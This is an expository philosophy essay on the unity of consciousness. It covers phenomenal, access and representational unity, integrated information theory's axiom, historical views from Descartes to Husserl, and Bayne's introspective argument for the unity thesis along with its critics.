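# The unity of consciousness as an introspective axiom, and its critics

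## What it means to say that experience is one

The unity of consciousness is the way the many things a person experiences at one moment seem to belong to a single experience. Descartes used it to argue that the mind is immaterial, and philosophers still disagree about what it amounts to and whether it can fail. Many hold that experience is always a single whole and that anyone can confirm this by introspection. The same claim is an axiom of integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's account of consciousness. Critics reply that introspection shows much less than this, and some think the claim is false.

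The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) introduces the subject with Mary, a driver waiting at a red light while a long line of protesters crosses the road. "Goodnight Irene" is playing on the radio, the steering wheel is warm under her fingers, and she thinks that it is a good day. Philosophers call a state an experience if there is something it is like to be in it. Mary seems to have several experiences: seeing the street, hearing the song, and feeling the wheel. Yet she hears the song while she sees the street and feels the wheel, and it is natural to say that the whole moment is one experience.

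The encyclopedia lists ten senses in which experience can be one, and says the list is incomplete. Most of the debate involves five of them, and people who argue about whether consciousness is unified often have different ones in mind.

### Five senses of "one"

The dispute centres on *phenomenal unity*. Two experiences are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have both together. There is something it is like for Mary to hear the song, and something it is like for her to feel the warm wheel. If the two are phenomenally unified, there is also something it is like for her to hear the song while feeling the wheel. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) describe this joint experience as subsuming the other two, meaning that what it is like to have each of them is an aspect of what it is like to have the joint one. If a single experience subsumes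 everything Mary is experiencing at that moment, it is her total experience. The contents need not suit each other. Even if the song grated on her mood and she described herself as scattered, there could still be something it was like to have all these experiences at once.

Two experiences have *access unity* when their contents are available together for report, reasoning and action. Mary can tell a passenger about both the song and the wheel, and she can weigh both in deciding whether to open a window, which would cool the car but drown out the radio. Her experiences have access unity as long as she could do these things, even if she never does.

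*Representational unity* holds between contents that combine into a further content, as letters combine into a word. Mary hears the notes as a tune, and she sees the colour, shape and motion of the car in front as one moving car (psychologists call this binding). The tune and the warmth of the wheel don't combine into a further content, although she can report them together and there seems to be something it is like to experience them together. Bayne and Chalmers point out that representational unity can't be defined as sharing a location instead, because some experiences have no location in their content. Mary's thought that it is a good day is an example.

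Bayne and Chalmers also argue that experiences can be phenomenally unified even when their contents are not all accessible together. They draw on an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly flashed a grid of twelve letters, in three rows of four, and after the grid had gone a tone told the subjects which row to report. They got 3.3 of the four letters right on average, whichever row the tone picked out. When asked for the whole grid, they averaged 4.5 of the twelve. So any one row seems to have been accessible, but not all three together. Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to think that a subject's experience was therefore divided into rows. Whether each letter looked sharp or hazy, there was something it was like to see them all together. They grant that the whole grid may have been accessible and then lost in the act of reporting. Their conceptual point would still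 hold, because it requires only that a mind with such limited access be coherent.

The opposite case is what philosophers call a zombie, here a duplicate of Mary that processes information and behaves exactly as she does but has no conscious experience. It would assemble notes into a tune and could tell the passenger about the song and the wheel, so in a good sense it would have access and representational unity. It would lack phenomenal unity because it would have no experiences to unify. Zombies need not be possible for the example to show that these concepts differ. Representational unity can also occur without access unity. In subliminal perception, for example, a visual system might combine the letters on a placard into a word without making that word available for report.

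Descartes used "one" in yet another sense, to mean having no parts. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary's experience at a given moment contains an experience of the street, another of the song and another of the warmth. William James thought it does not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Unity of Consciousness* list John Searle and Michael Tye as sharing this view. They hold that Mary has a single experience with complex content. Tye compares experiences to statues, since a lump of clay inside a statue is not usually a smaller statue. Bayne (2010), in the chapter *Phenomenal Unity*, answers that experiences are events, and that events often contain events of their own kind, as battles contain smaller battles. He prefers to count experiences by subject, time and phenomenal property (a specific way that things feel), which gives Mary a great many experiences nested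 inside a total one. Masrour (2020), in *The Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, instead counts one experience for each object experienced, so the moving car gets one and the song another.

Bayne doubts that there is a single right way to count experiences, and says that counting them is more like counting the objects in a room than counting the beans in a dish. That seems correct, so "Mary is having one experience" can be true on one way of counting and false on another without any change in Mary. Phenomenal unity doesn't depend on the count. A whole that has experiences as parts can be phenomenally unified, and the definition doesn't rule out two partless experiences occurring in one person with nothing joining them. Philosophers who deny that experiences have parts can restate most of the debate in terms of how the aspects of a single experience are unified.

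The remaining sense is *subject unity*, which experiences have when they belong to the same subject. Bayne and Chalmers set this sense aside because all of a subject's experiences belong to that subject by definition. If Mary hears the song and feels the warmth, then she does both, but it takes a further premise to conclude that there is something it is like for her to do both. Bayne and Chalmers draw a comparison with belief. A person can believe one thing and believe another without ever believing the conjunction, because the person never brings the two beliefs together. They suspect that a subject's experiences can't be separated in this way, but they treat this as a substantive claim about consciousness. Their definition of phenomenal unity excludes the reverse case, in which unified experiences have no shared subject, because it refers to what it is like *for a subject* to have both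 experiences. Anyone who thinks that experiences in different subjects could be unified has to drop those words from the definition.

All of this concerns experience at a single moment. How experiences are unified over time, as when Mary hears one note as continuing the last, is a separate question.

### Four claims

Even with phenomenal unity fixed as the sense at issue, "experience is one" can express claims of very different strength:

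1. Each experience is a whole.
2. All my present experiences form one whole.
3. Every human subject's experiences, at any moment, form one whole.
4. Every possible subject's experiences at a moment must form one whole.

When someone arrives at the second of these by looking inward, the result is a *unity judgement*. The last is the *unity thesis*.

The claim that each experience is a whole is easy to grant. Suppose that Mary's seeing and hearing were unified with each other but cut off from her feeling of the wheel. She would then have two experiences, a sight-with-sound and a warmth, and each would be a whole. If the sight were also cut off from the sound, she would have three. No discovery about Mary could be a counterexample, because if we found a gap inside what looked like one experience, we would count two. Masrour finds the claim nearly trivial for a related reason, because the parts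 of almost anything are united in that thing, as a nose and eyes are united in a face. Supporting the claim takes little more than reflection on what we count as an experience. IIT's axiom is a claim of this sort as worded in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which describes experience as "a whole, irreducible to separate experiences". This wording leaves open how many such wholes a subject might have.

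The divided Mary, however, is a counterexample to the next claim. Each of her experiences is a whole, but her experiences do not form one whole. So the unity of each experience does not entail the unity of a subject's experiences. It is easy to mistakenly infer the second from the first when someone looks inward, finds no divisions in the experience they are attending to, and concludes that they have only one experience. Introspection would support that conclusion only if it could detect any experience separate from the rest.

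Because my own case is only one sample, a claim about all human beings needs evidence from what other people report and do, including infants, patients with brain damage and people in unusual states. A single clear exception would refute the claim, so it is the most vulnerable of the four to clinical findings. But even if no human exception were ever found, the unity thesis would remain unproved, because human brains might just happen to be wired in a way that keeps experience unified. Showing that experience must be unified requires an argument from the nature of experience or from the concept of a subject.

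When Bayne says in his later work that a subject's experiences must be unified, the "must" is biological, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On his view, the subject is an animal, and unity is part of its design. A design can tolerate breakdowns, so his claim is stronger than a generalisation about healthy humans but weaker than a truth about every possible subject.

Masrour poses a dilemma about the word "subject" in the unity thesis. If a subject is a creature that can have beliefs and desires, the thesis is probably false, since many theorists think that one such creature can have two separate streams of consciousness. If a subject is a point of view to which experiences are given, the thesis is true but empty, because it would hold even if none of Mary's experiences were unified with any other. Each experience would then have its own point of view, and every point of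 view would still be unified. Masrour concludes that a claim about the nature of consciousness shouldn't mention subjects. A defender of the thesis can resist this conclusion only by specifying a sense of "subject" that doesn't already presuppose unity.

### Introspection and axioms

In *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, another chapter of his 2010 book, Bayne writes that the thesis gets its plausibility largely from introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), no simple account of introspection is widely accepted. Nearly everyone agrees that it yields judgements only about one's own mind, and only about what is going on in it now or a moment ago. If Mary sees her smile in the car mirror and concludes that she is happy, she isn't introspecting, because her passenger could learn this in the same way. Many philosophers also require that the judgement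 be fairly direct, that it detect a state that was already there, and that it take some special effort, but each of these requirements has opponents. For the dispute about unity, it is enough to define introspection as attending to one's own current experience and judging what it is like.

On this definition, introspection produces a judgement, which can be mistaken about the experience it describes. Introspection is also restricted to one's own present mind, so it bears directly on "all my present experiences form one whole" and on nothing stronger, since Mary can't introspect her passenger or herself yesterday. The requirement of detection matters because if looking inward produced the togetherness that Mary reports, her report would be no evidence about the moment before she looked.

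An axiom in the traditional sense, as Albantakis and colleagues describe it, is a statement that one assumes to be true without inferring it from any other and uses as a starting point for inference. IIT's axioms must also be immediately given in experience and irrefutably true of every conceivable experience, so a claim that is true only of humans, or that took decades of research to discover, would not qualify. IIT's account of how obvious they are has changed. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) called them self-evident truths. *Axioms & Postulates* (Hendren, Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) says that they are not necessarily self-evident, but that anyone who tries to doubt one will end up confirming it.

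Bayne (2018) argues in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* that an axiom about consciousness must hold for infants, people with brain damage, other animals and machines, as far as any of them are conscious. Bayne also argues that if reasonable people reflect on a claim and still don't find it compelling, that is evidence against its being an axiom. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objects to the second point in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*. In Mørch's view, an axiom need only be self-evident on introspection, so dissent based on some other theory doesn't count against it, and people can misjudge their own experience. Mørch accepts that the defender must then give a reason for trusting one side's introspective judgements over the other's, and suggests that experimental support for integrated information theory could provide one.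 This is a sensible reply, but it gives up some of what made axioms attractive, because a claim that relies on experiments needs proof.

In the same Brains Blog symposium, Colin Klein compares IIT's axioms to Euclid's postulates, which for centuries looked both obvious and true of the world. Then mathematicians found consistent geometries that contradict the postulate about parallel lines, and one of these turned out to fit spacetime better. Klein suggests treating a set of axioms as defining a class of models, and asking separately whether anything real belongs to that class. On this reading, the statement that experience is a whole would define what IIT is a theory of, and IIT's defenders would still have to show that Mary's experience at the traffic light is the kind of thing the statement describes.

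## Unity as something given, from Descartes to Husserl

Philosophers treated the unity of experience as something they could find by reflection long before anyone called it an axiom. Descartes, Hume and Husserl reported different findings, and each drew conclusions that went beyond what he reported. Descartes reported a mind without parts, while Hume reported only particular perceptions. Husserl could find no ego in 1901 but said in 1913 that he had found one.

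### Finding no parts and having no parts

Descartes, in the *Sixth Meditation* (1641), gives an argument for the immateriality of the mind that he thinks would be enough even if he had no other:

1. When I consider myself purely as a thinking thing, I cannot distinguish any parts in myself.
2. So my mind has no parts.
3. Every body has parts, because I can divide any extended thing in thought.
4. So my mind is not a body.

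Only the opening line reports what Descartes finds when he reflects. The next line is a claim about what the mind is, and it doesn't follow from that report. Similarly, being unable to distinguish any ingredients in a glass of water doesn't show that water is an element.

Descartes would say that he understands himself to be "something quite single and complete", which is more than failing to find parts. In the synopsis of the *Meditations*, he adds that we can't conceive of half a mind, though we can conceive of half of any body, however small. This is a better argument, but its inference about minds is riskier than its inference about bodies. He concludes that a body can be divided because he can conceive of dividing it, and that a mind can't be divided because he can't conceive of dividing it. The failure may lie in his powers of conception. His general rule, that God can bring about whatever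 Descartes clearly and distinctly understands, would help only if he clearly understood that the mind has no parts.

He also answers an objection. Willing, understanding and sensing might look like parts of the mind, but Descartes replies that one and the same mind does all three. That is true and doesn't settle the matter. One company buys, sells and advertises, and it may have a department for each. The argument is also about the thinker, so even a successful version would leave phenomenal unity open. (Integrated information theory appeals to Descartes too, but it doesn't share his dualism.)

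In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume also looks inward but reports something different. When he looks for himself, he always finds some particular perception, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and he never catches himself without one. He concludes that a person is "a bundle or collection of different perceptions" and that there is properly no simplicity in the mind at any one time. He compares the mind to a theatre, but adds that we have no notion of the place where the scenes appear and that the mind consists only of the perceptions themselves.

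Hume's introspective report has a theory behind it. He holds that if things are distinct, we can distinguish them and separate them in thought, and that whatever we can separate in thought can exist separately. Since perceptions are distinct, he concludes that each could exist alone, with no self to support it. He imagines a mind reduced below the life of an oyster, with a single perception of thirst. That mind would contain only the thirst, and he thinks that adding more perceptions could never add a self. Descartes had argued in a similar way that because we can conceive of mind and body apart, they are distinct, and so the soul is a separate substance.

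Hume allows, with some irony, that a person who claims to perceive something simple and continuing in himself "may be in the right as well as I". His remark still raises a problem for anyone who relies on introspection alone to settle the question, because they have no way to decide between two careful people who look inward and disagree.

A year later, in an Appendix, Hume admitted that he was in a labyrinth. He had separated the perceptions from one another and couldn't explain what binds them together in our thought. He named two principles that he could neither give up nor make consistent: that our distinct perceptions are distinct existences, and that the mind never perceives any real connection among distinct existences. These principles don't contradict each other. They create a problem only if perceptions form a whole and something has to account for it. Hume says that a simple self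 in which perceptions inhered would remove the difficulty, as would a real connection that the mind could perceive, but he had ruled out both.

Hume never explains exactly what had gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the problem may have been how strongly consciousness appears to be more than a bundle of independent perceptions. Most of Hume's discussion is about successive perceptions, so it would be rash to read the Appendix as being about a single moment. Still, in his summary of the *Treatise*, Hume describes the perceptions as "all united together, but without any perfect simplicity or identity". He rejects Descartes's claim that the mind is simple without denying that its perceptions belong together.

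### Unity as a condition of knowledge

One argument that the soul is simple doesn't depend on anyone's failure to find parts in it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant calls this the Achilles of all such arguments. Suppose that something made of parts thinks a verse, and that each part contains one word. None of the parts thinks the verse, and words divided among different beings never add up to a verse. So only something without parts could think the whole verse.

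Kant replies that the argument needs a premise nobody can establish: that many representations (his general word for perceptions, thoughts and the like) can form one thought only in an absolutely simple subject. Analysing concepts can't establish it, because the unity of a thought made up of many representations is collective. As far as concepts go, many things acting together might produce that unity, just as the motion of a body combines the motions of its parts. Experience can't establish the premise either, because it never teaches us that something is necessary. The 2017 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarises Kant's point as the claim that unified consciousness would be no more or less mysterious in a system of components than in something simple.

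He also explains why the conclusion is so tempting. The "I" in "I think" is simple because it is empty. It picks out whoever is thinking without describing them, so I find no parts in it. But a simple representation can represent a complex thing, just as a dot on a map can represent a town with many streets. I think this correctly explains why Descartes inferred that he had no parts from the fact that he could find none.

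Kant also says that to represent another thinking being, I have to put myself in its place and lend it my own "I". This bears directly on the thesis that every possible subject is unified. If he is right, I will find the same unity in every thinker I imagine because I put it there.

In discussing the self over time, Kant uses the example of an elastic ball that strikes another and passes on all its motion. He imagines a series of substances that pass on their states in the same way, each giving the next its own states and all those it has received, together with the consciousness of them. The last substance would be conscious of all these states as its own, although no single substance had been through them all. So a person could have a sincere and vivid sense of having been one substance throughout, even if they had been a series of substances.

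Kant did think that unity was indispensable, but his argument doesn't depend on observing it. In the second edition (1787), he argues that I must be able to attach "I think" to each of my representations, since otherwise a representation would be impossible, or at least nothing to me. Attaching "I think" to them one at a time isn't enough. If Mary thinks "I hear a song" and "I feel warmth", she can recognise the same "I" in both only if she can bring the song and the warmth together in one consciousness. Knowing an object also requires this kind of combination. To know a line, Kant says, I must draw it and hold its parts together as I do so. He holds that the understanding does this combining, and that it can never come through the senses. A perceiver who found experience already combined would therefore be finding the result of the understanding's activity.

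This argument supports a narrower conclusion. The principle is that all *my* representations must meet the condition under which I can call them mine. Kant calls it analytic, meaning that its truth follows from the concepts in it. A feeling of warmth that Mary could never bring together with her hearing would fail the condition and so wouldn't count as hers, but the principle doesn't rule out such a feeling occurring in her. Kant also requires only that she be *able* to unite her representations. And he limits the principle to minds like ours, which have to receive their material from elsewhere. A mind that produced its objects just by representing them would need no special act of combination, although he adds that we can't form the least conception of such a mind.

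### One reality, with or without parts

Franz Brentano returned to treating unity as something we perceive. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), he asks whether "consciousness" is a name like "herd", which covers many independent things, or the name of a single thing. Dewalque (2017), in *Brentano's Mind*, illustrates the question with someone at a jazz concert who sees the pianist, hears the notes, judges the performance masterful and wants to buy the record. Brentano answers that these acts are parts of one thing. He calls them divisives, parts that we get by dividing a single thing in thought, like half an atom. He agrees with Hume that the mind isn't simple but rejects his comparison of it to a bundle. A bundle needs a string, and experience reveals none. Mental acts also depend on one another, unlike the sticks in a bundle, which merely lie side by side. For example,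 the listener can't judge the performance masterful without having it before his mind.

Brentano also argued from comparison. A blind man who hears and a deaf man who sees can't together compare a sound with a colour, even if they live in the same house or are physically joined. He concluded that one and the same reality must represent both the sound and the colour for them to be compared. This is a good reason to think that comparing two things takes a single state that covers both, but it applies only to things that someone does compare, or could.

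Brentano's main claim has the same restriction. Dewalque quotes him as saying that simultaneous mental acts belong to one reality "only if they are inwardly perceived as existing together". This condition allows for the divided Mary, who would inwardly perceive her seeing and hearing together and her feeling of warmth apart from them. Commentators nonetheless often treat Brentano as an early defender of the unity thesis, and he did hold that every mental state is conscious.

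James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), took the argument about comparison much further to attack the theory that complex mental states are compounds of simpler ones. His example adapts Kant's verse, with people in place of the parts of a thinker. He imagines twelve men, each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether they stand in a row or are jammed together, and however hard each man thinks of his word, he argues, there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere.

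James thinks the case is general. However closely a hundred feelings are packed together, each remains what it was, "shut in its own skin". If a consciousness of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the others. An idea of *a* plus an idea of *b* is two ideas, while an idea of *a* and *b* together is a single idea, in which whatever knows *a* also knows *b*. James compares treating them as the same to thinking that the square of *a* plus the square of *b* equals the square of their sum.

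James also answers Kant's example of the moving body. He argues that every combination we know of is an effect on something other than the things combined. Muscle fibres pull together only because they share a tendon, and a statue is one thing only for a spectator. So collective unity of the kind Kant had in mind would exist for an onlooker, and it wouldn't explain how the thinker could have a thought of the whole verse.

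James leaves open whether there is a simple soul. He concludes only that states which know many things together are "single new facts", with no smaller mental states inside them. The process behind such a state can be arbitrarily complex. He suggests that a musical tone corresponds to one total brain process, in which thousands of separate vibrations have already merged before any feeling arises. He also points out that cutting the paths between one area of the brain and the rest breaks up consciousness. If feelings could fuse by themselves, they should still combine across the cut.

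James later described the consciousness of the whole alphabet as a twenty-seventh fact, which replaces the twenty-six separate consciousnesses of letters and doesn't contain them (Brook and Raymont, *Unity of Consciousness*, 2006). Anyone who thinks that experiences have parts therefore has to explain how combining experiences also combines their contents.

I think James's example of the twelve men shows that twelve separate experiences are not enough for an experience of the sentence, but not that an experience of the sentence has no experiences as parts. The men begin with separate minds, so the example doesn't cover parts that were never separate, such as Brentano's divisives, which we get by dividing a whole. Dewalque suggests that the mereological view, on which mental acts are parts of one whole, can survive James's objections if we understand "parts" in the right way. James himself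 comes close to this when he writes, at the start of his chapter on the stream of thought, that no one ever had a simple sensation by itself.

### A stream that makes itself appear

Edmund Husserl, a student of Brentano, founded phenomenology, the attempt to describe the structure of experience as we live through it, without relying on theories about what causes it. In the *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901), he explained the unity of experience without a separate ego to hold it together. The contents of experience combine according to laws that depend on what kinds of content they are, and the resulting groups combine into larger ones until they form a single whole. For the purposes of phenomenology, the ego is just this whole.

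These laws come from Husserl's theory of parts. He distinguished pieces, which could exist on their own, as a horse's head could, from moments, which couldn't. A colour is a moment because it has to spread over some area. When one part needs another in this way, nothing else has to join them, and Husserl held that all real unity rests on such dependence. This reveals a weak point in Hume's argument, because Hume assumed that whatever we can distinguish could exist separately. We can distinguish the pitch of a note from its loudness, but neither could occur alone.

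It is harder to see how dependence could unify the song with the warmth of the steering wheel. Mary could let go of the wheel and still hear the song, so neither experience seems to depend on the other. Husserl's work on time connects them differently. He lectured on time in 1905 and revised the material for years, and Martin Heidegger published an edition in 1928. The edition's main example is hearing a melody.

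Suppose Mary hears the first three notes of a tune. If each note vanished from her consciousness as the next began, she would hear three separate notes, never a tune. If the earlier notes stayed unchanged, she would hear all three at once, as a chord or a jumble. So when the third note sounds, the first two must still be present to her, but *as past*. Husserl concluded that every moment of hearing has three aspects: a *primal impression* of the note sounding now, a *retention* of the notes that have just sounded, and a *protention*, an often vague anticipation of what is about to come. Protention is why a wrong note can startle someone who wasn't consciously predicting anything.

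Retention is part of the original hearing, which makes it different from remembering in the usual sense. If Mary runs through the tune again tomorrow, she will call up a past hearing from its beginning. Retention also differs from an echo, which is a sound we hear now. Adding a faint present sound to a loud one doesn't make either of them past. Brentano had once proposed that imagination supplies the earlier notes, and Husserl objected that we would then never perceive a succession, because we would only imagine the part that was over.

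Retention also holds on to earlier retentions. When the third note sounds, Mary retains her hearing of the second note, and that hearing already contained a retention of the first. Husserl therefore said that retention points in two directions. It makes Mary aware of the notes, which belong to one tune, and of the earlier phases of her own hearing, which belong to one flow. He thought that the flow of consciousness produces its own unity, though he admitted that this sounds shocking, even absurd. The alternative was a regress in which Mary would need a second process to be aware of the flow, a third to be aware of the second, and so on. Husserl stopped the regress by saying that the flow appears in its own flowing, without an observer outside it.

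Husserl says that impressions that begin together and sink into the past together share one form of "now". This connects the song and the warmth. The note and the warmth are both present, then both just past, in the same way and at the same rate, whether or not their contents depend on each other.

By *Ideas I* (1913) Husserl had added a *pure ego*, the subject that is directed at the song when Mary listens and at the road when she looks. It stays the same while experiences come and go, and it is not part of any of them. Husserl cites Kant's "I think" in support. He also says that every present experience has a fringe of others occurring at the same time, as well as a before and an after, and that all of these belong to one ego. He claims that one pure ego and one stream of experience necessarily go together. According to Husserl, we can follow the stream from one stretch to the next without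 limit, and we grasp its unity as an idea of where that process leads. On his account, then, we are never given the unity of the whole stream in the way that we are given the unity of a short tune.

### Whether the description holds for every possible experience

Husserl wanted his findings to hold beyond his own experience. His method begins by setting aside whether the things experienced are real, so it wouldn't matter if Mary were dreaming the traffic light. He then takes one experience, such as hearing a note, and varies it freely in imagination, changing the pitch, the loudness, the instrument or the listener's mood. Whatever no variation can remove belongs to the essence of that kind of experience and so, he thinks, to every possible case of it. He compared this with geometry, where no one measures a thousand triangles before drawing a general conclusion. But he also thought that phenomenology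 was a descriptive science that couldn't be deduced from a few axioms as geometry can.

Husserl's analysis of melody is the method's best result because the argument doesn't rest on imagination alone. He considers what would happen if earlier notes vanished or if they stayed as they were, and neither alternative fits what we hear. Anyone who doubts the description can check these steps. But the argument shows only that whoever hears a succession *as* a succession must have something like retention. It doesn't rule out a creature whose experience never presents anything as coming after anything else.

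Imaginative variation gives much less support to the claim that all of a subject's simultaneous experiences are together. Suppose I try to imagine a feeling of warmth, occurring in me now, that is entirely cut off from what I hear. If I imagine feeling it while I hear the radio, I have put it back in the same stream. If I imagine it going on without me, it seems to be someone else's feeling. Neither attempt produces a second stream in one person, but both would fail even if such a stream were possible. This is the problem Kant warned about, that I lend my own "I" to every thinker I imagine. Saying that each pure ego has just one stream doesn't help unless we can count pure egos without counting streams.

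A careful phenomenologist might also describe his experience wrongly. Husserl answered the objection that reflecting on an experience alters it by saying that anyone who raises it must rely on reflection to know what the experience was like before. This is a fair answer to a sceptic who rejects all reflection, but it doesn't show that any particular description is right, and modern critics of introspection need only doubt particular descriptions. Husserl later allowed, in *Formal and Transcendental Logic* (1929), that even evidence which seems to exclude all doubt can turn out to be deceptive, although it takes further evidence to expose it.

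Husserl's own change of mind about the ego is the best example. In the first edition of the *Logical Investigations*, he discussed philosophers who believed in a pure ego at the centre of all experience, and said he could not find it. In the second edition, in 1913, he kept the passage but added a footnote saying that he had since found it. He explained that his distaste for bad metaphysics of the ego had led him astray. Even if he was right about that, a highly practised observer of experience had missed for years something he came to regard as present in every experience he had. Further introspection seems unlikely to settle the matter, because Husserl says in *Ideas I* that the pure ego, considered apart from what it is directed at, has no describable content.

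## The argument from introspection to necessary unity

Modern defenders of necessary unity claim less for introspection than Husserl did. The current unity thesis comes from Bayne and Chalmers, who wanted a version that was neither trivially true nor obviously false. They framed it in terms of phenomenal unity because subject unity would make the thesis trivial, and Sperling's experiment suggests that access unity would make it false.

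They also consider a weaker thesis, that any two of a subject's experiences are unified. If Mary, the driver at the red light, has finitely many experiences, this thesis leads to the same result. Suppose that one experience includes the song and the warmth, and another includes the street and her thought about the day. By the weaker thesis, a further experience must include both of these and everything in them. The two theses might differ only if a subject has infinitely many experiences.

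They believe the thesis mainly because its failure seems inconceivable. They find it difficult or impossible to imagine a subject who has two experiences at once without there being something it is like to have both, and they suspect the idea is incoherent. But they call this only an initial case for the thesis, since some possible situations may be beyond human imagination, and they are not certain the thesis is true. Their caution is justified because the argument has the same weakness as Husserl's imaginative variation. The attempt to imagine disunity would fail even if disunity were possible.

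### From one mind to every human mind

In *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, Bayne relies on induction instead. His argument runs:

1. When I introspect, I judge that all my present experiences are unified, and I am right.
2. My experiences are also unified when I am not introspecting.
3. Other human beings are like me in this respect.
4. So the experiences that any human being has at one time are unified.

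Bayne defends introspection only for some judgements. He compares it to eyesight, which is good for telling the colour of a nearby phone box on a sunny day but bad for identifying a small animal running past on a winter night. The doubt about the unity judgement comes from research on how much we experience at once. Many people feel that they take in a whole detailed scene, yet subjects can reliably track only about four moving objects among distractors. In an experiment that Grimes published in 1996, over half the subjects failed to notice when two cowboys in a picture swapped heads during an eye movement, although they knew to expect such changes. If introspection misleads us about how rich experience is, it might also mislead us about whether experience is unified.

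Bayne replies that noticing a change requires comparing before and after as well as experiencing the thing that changed, so the subjects may have seen the heads both times. He adds that introspection could be wrong about the capacity of experience and right about its structure. This seems correct, because a sparse experience can be just as unified as a rich one, so people could misjudge how much they experience without being wrong that it is unified.

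Another limit on introspection is a more serious problem for the argument. In *Unity, Mereology and Connectivity*, Masrour suggests that introspection is limited by working memory, and asks how anyone could then introspect their whole experience at once. Mary might find that the song and the warmth are together, then that the song and the street are together, and conclude that all her experiences are. But she would have reached that conclusion partly by reasoning, and it would cover only the experiences she can introspect.

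The premise about unintrospected experience faces what Bayne calls the refrigerator light problem. Anyone who opens the door to check the light will find it on, and introspection might similarly create the unity it finds. Bayne answers that we suspect the door of turning on the light only because we know how refrigerators work, and that we have no similar reason to suspect that introspection unifies experience. He thinks it more likely that introspection is a late addition to older mechanisms for perceiving the body and its surroundings, and that these mechanisms already unify experience in simpler creatures. He also suggests that people have a background sense of unity throughout waking life, even when they aren't attending to their experience. But he counts this sense as a form of introspection, so it can't show what experience is like without introspection.

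Bayne takes a related objection more seriously. Unity might depend on something that usually accompanies introspection, such as working memory or the ability to think about oneself. If so, it would be most likely to fail in conditions such as delirium, dreaming or dementia, when people are least able to notice the failure. Bayne suspects that unity is too basic to need much of either ability, but he admits that this is only a hunch. More introspection couldn't confirm it, because introspection works badly or not at all in the doubtful cases.

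Bayne makes a good case for generalising from one person to everyone, which looks like the weakest step in the argument. The strength of the inference depends on how much the trait varies between people. His love of Vegemite is little reason to think that anyone else loves it, but if a substance poisons him, it will probably poison other people. He expects the structure of experience to vary little among healthy adults, because it probably depends on deep and stable features of how the mind is organised. We already reason from our own case when we assume that other people are conscious.

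Other people's introspective reports make it less likely that one person's experience is unusual. But they can't show whether experience is unified when no one is introspecting, because everyone who reports on the structure of their experience is introspecting. Bayne accepts that the argument has little force for infants or people with brain damage, whose experience we have to judge from their behaviour.

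He calls the argument "far from decisive" but thinks it gives a "respectable case" for the thesis, one that weakens as a person's state gets further from ordinary waking life. He still treats the thesis as "innocent until proven guilty", and most of the book examines evidence that might disprove it. Masrour objects that showing the clinical evidence to be compatible with unity gives no positive reason to believe in unity. So the introspective argument has to provide most of the positive support, and it supports a claim about healthy, wakeful adults much better than a claim about all human beings at all times.

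### What "necessarily" means here

The inductive argument does not show that experience *must* be unified. Bayne can accept this because he uses "necessarily" in a weak sense. In *The Phenomenal Field*, the opening chapter of the same book, he denies that unity is a conceptual or metaphysical truth about us, or even one grounded in the laws of nature. New kinds of surgery or further evolution might divide a stream of consciousness, and other species might be able to lose the unity of their consciousness. He claims that the mechanisms behind human consciousness always produce unified experience, and that we have no good reason to think a division has ever occurred in a human being.

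Masrour asks what kind of necessity this leaves, since a connection that surgery could break doesn't look very intimate. If it is the necessity of biological design, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets it, a patient with two streams of consciousness wouldn't refute the thesis, just as a person born with one kidney doesn't refute the claim that humans are built to have two. According to the encyclopedia, Bayne makes this point about split-brain patients as a fallback. But he also writes that we never have disunified experiences, and a single patient with two streams would refute that claim.

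Since subjects are animals on this view, Bayne can count them by counting people. This makes the thesis harder to defend. In their joint paper, Bayne and Chalmers noted that if a split-brain patient housed two subjects, each with unified experience, the unity thesis would still hold. Mendelovici (2011), in *Review of Tim Bayne’s The Unity of Consciousness*, points out that Bayne can't say this if subjects are animals, because the patient is only one animal. In his last chapter, Bayne argues instead that the self exists only in being represented by experience. All the experiences in one unified field represent the same self, and as Mendelovici explains, the unity thesis then becomes a conceptual truth. But this ties the number of selves to the number of fields, so we can no longer use the thesis to determine how many fields a person has.

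Even on the animal view, Bayne's thesis is far weaker than an axiom of integrated information theory, because it covers only human beings, while an axiom must hold for every conceivable experience. Bayne describes Cerberus, a two-headed dog that is one animal with two separate fields of experience. Cerberus is a counterexample to the claim that every conceivable animal has unified experience, but not to a thesis about human beings. He is also not a counterexample to the axiom as Albantakis and colleagues word it, because each of his two experiences could still be a whole. The thesis and the axiom therefore also differ in subject matter, since the thesis is about animals and the axiom is about individual experiences.

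### Three accounts of what unites experiences

In *Phenomenal Unity*, Bayne holds that experiences such as Mary's hearing and her feeling of warmth are unified because they are parts of one larger experience.

Barry Dainton starts from the relation between experiences that he calls co-consciousness, and thinks that nothing more basic explains it. *Co-consciousness*, a review of his book *Stream of Consciousness*, defines it as the relation between experiences, such as a pain in the foot and the sound of music, when someone experiences them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two approaches to two explanations of why two people are relatives. One is that both belong to the Jackson family, and the other is that a chain of parents and children connects them.

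It isn't obvious which explanation of unity is more basic. Masrour asks why we should think that experiences are unified because they belong to a whole, rather than that they form a whole because they are unified. Belonging to just any whole isn't enough. According to the encyclopedia, a liberal view of parts and wholes implies that one person's experience of a smell and another person's experience of a sound form a whole, though nobody experiences them together. Bayne needs the whole to be an experience, but it is hard to say what makes it one without saying that someone experiences its parts together, which is Dainton's relation. Critics of Dainton reply that we should accept an unexplained relation only if it explains more than its rivals.

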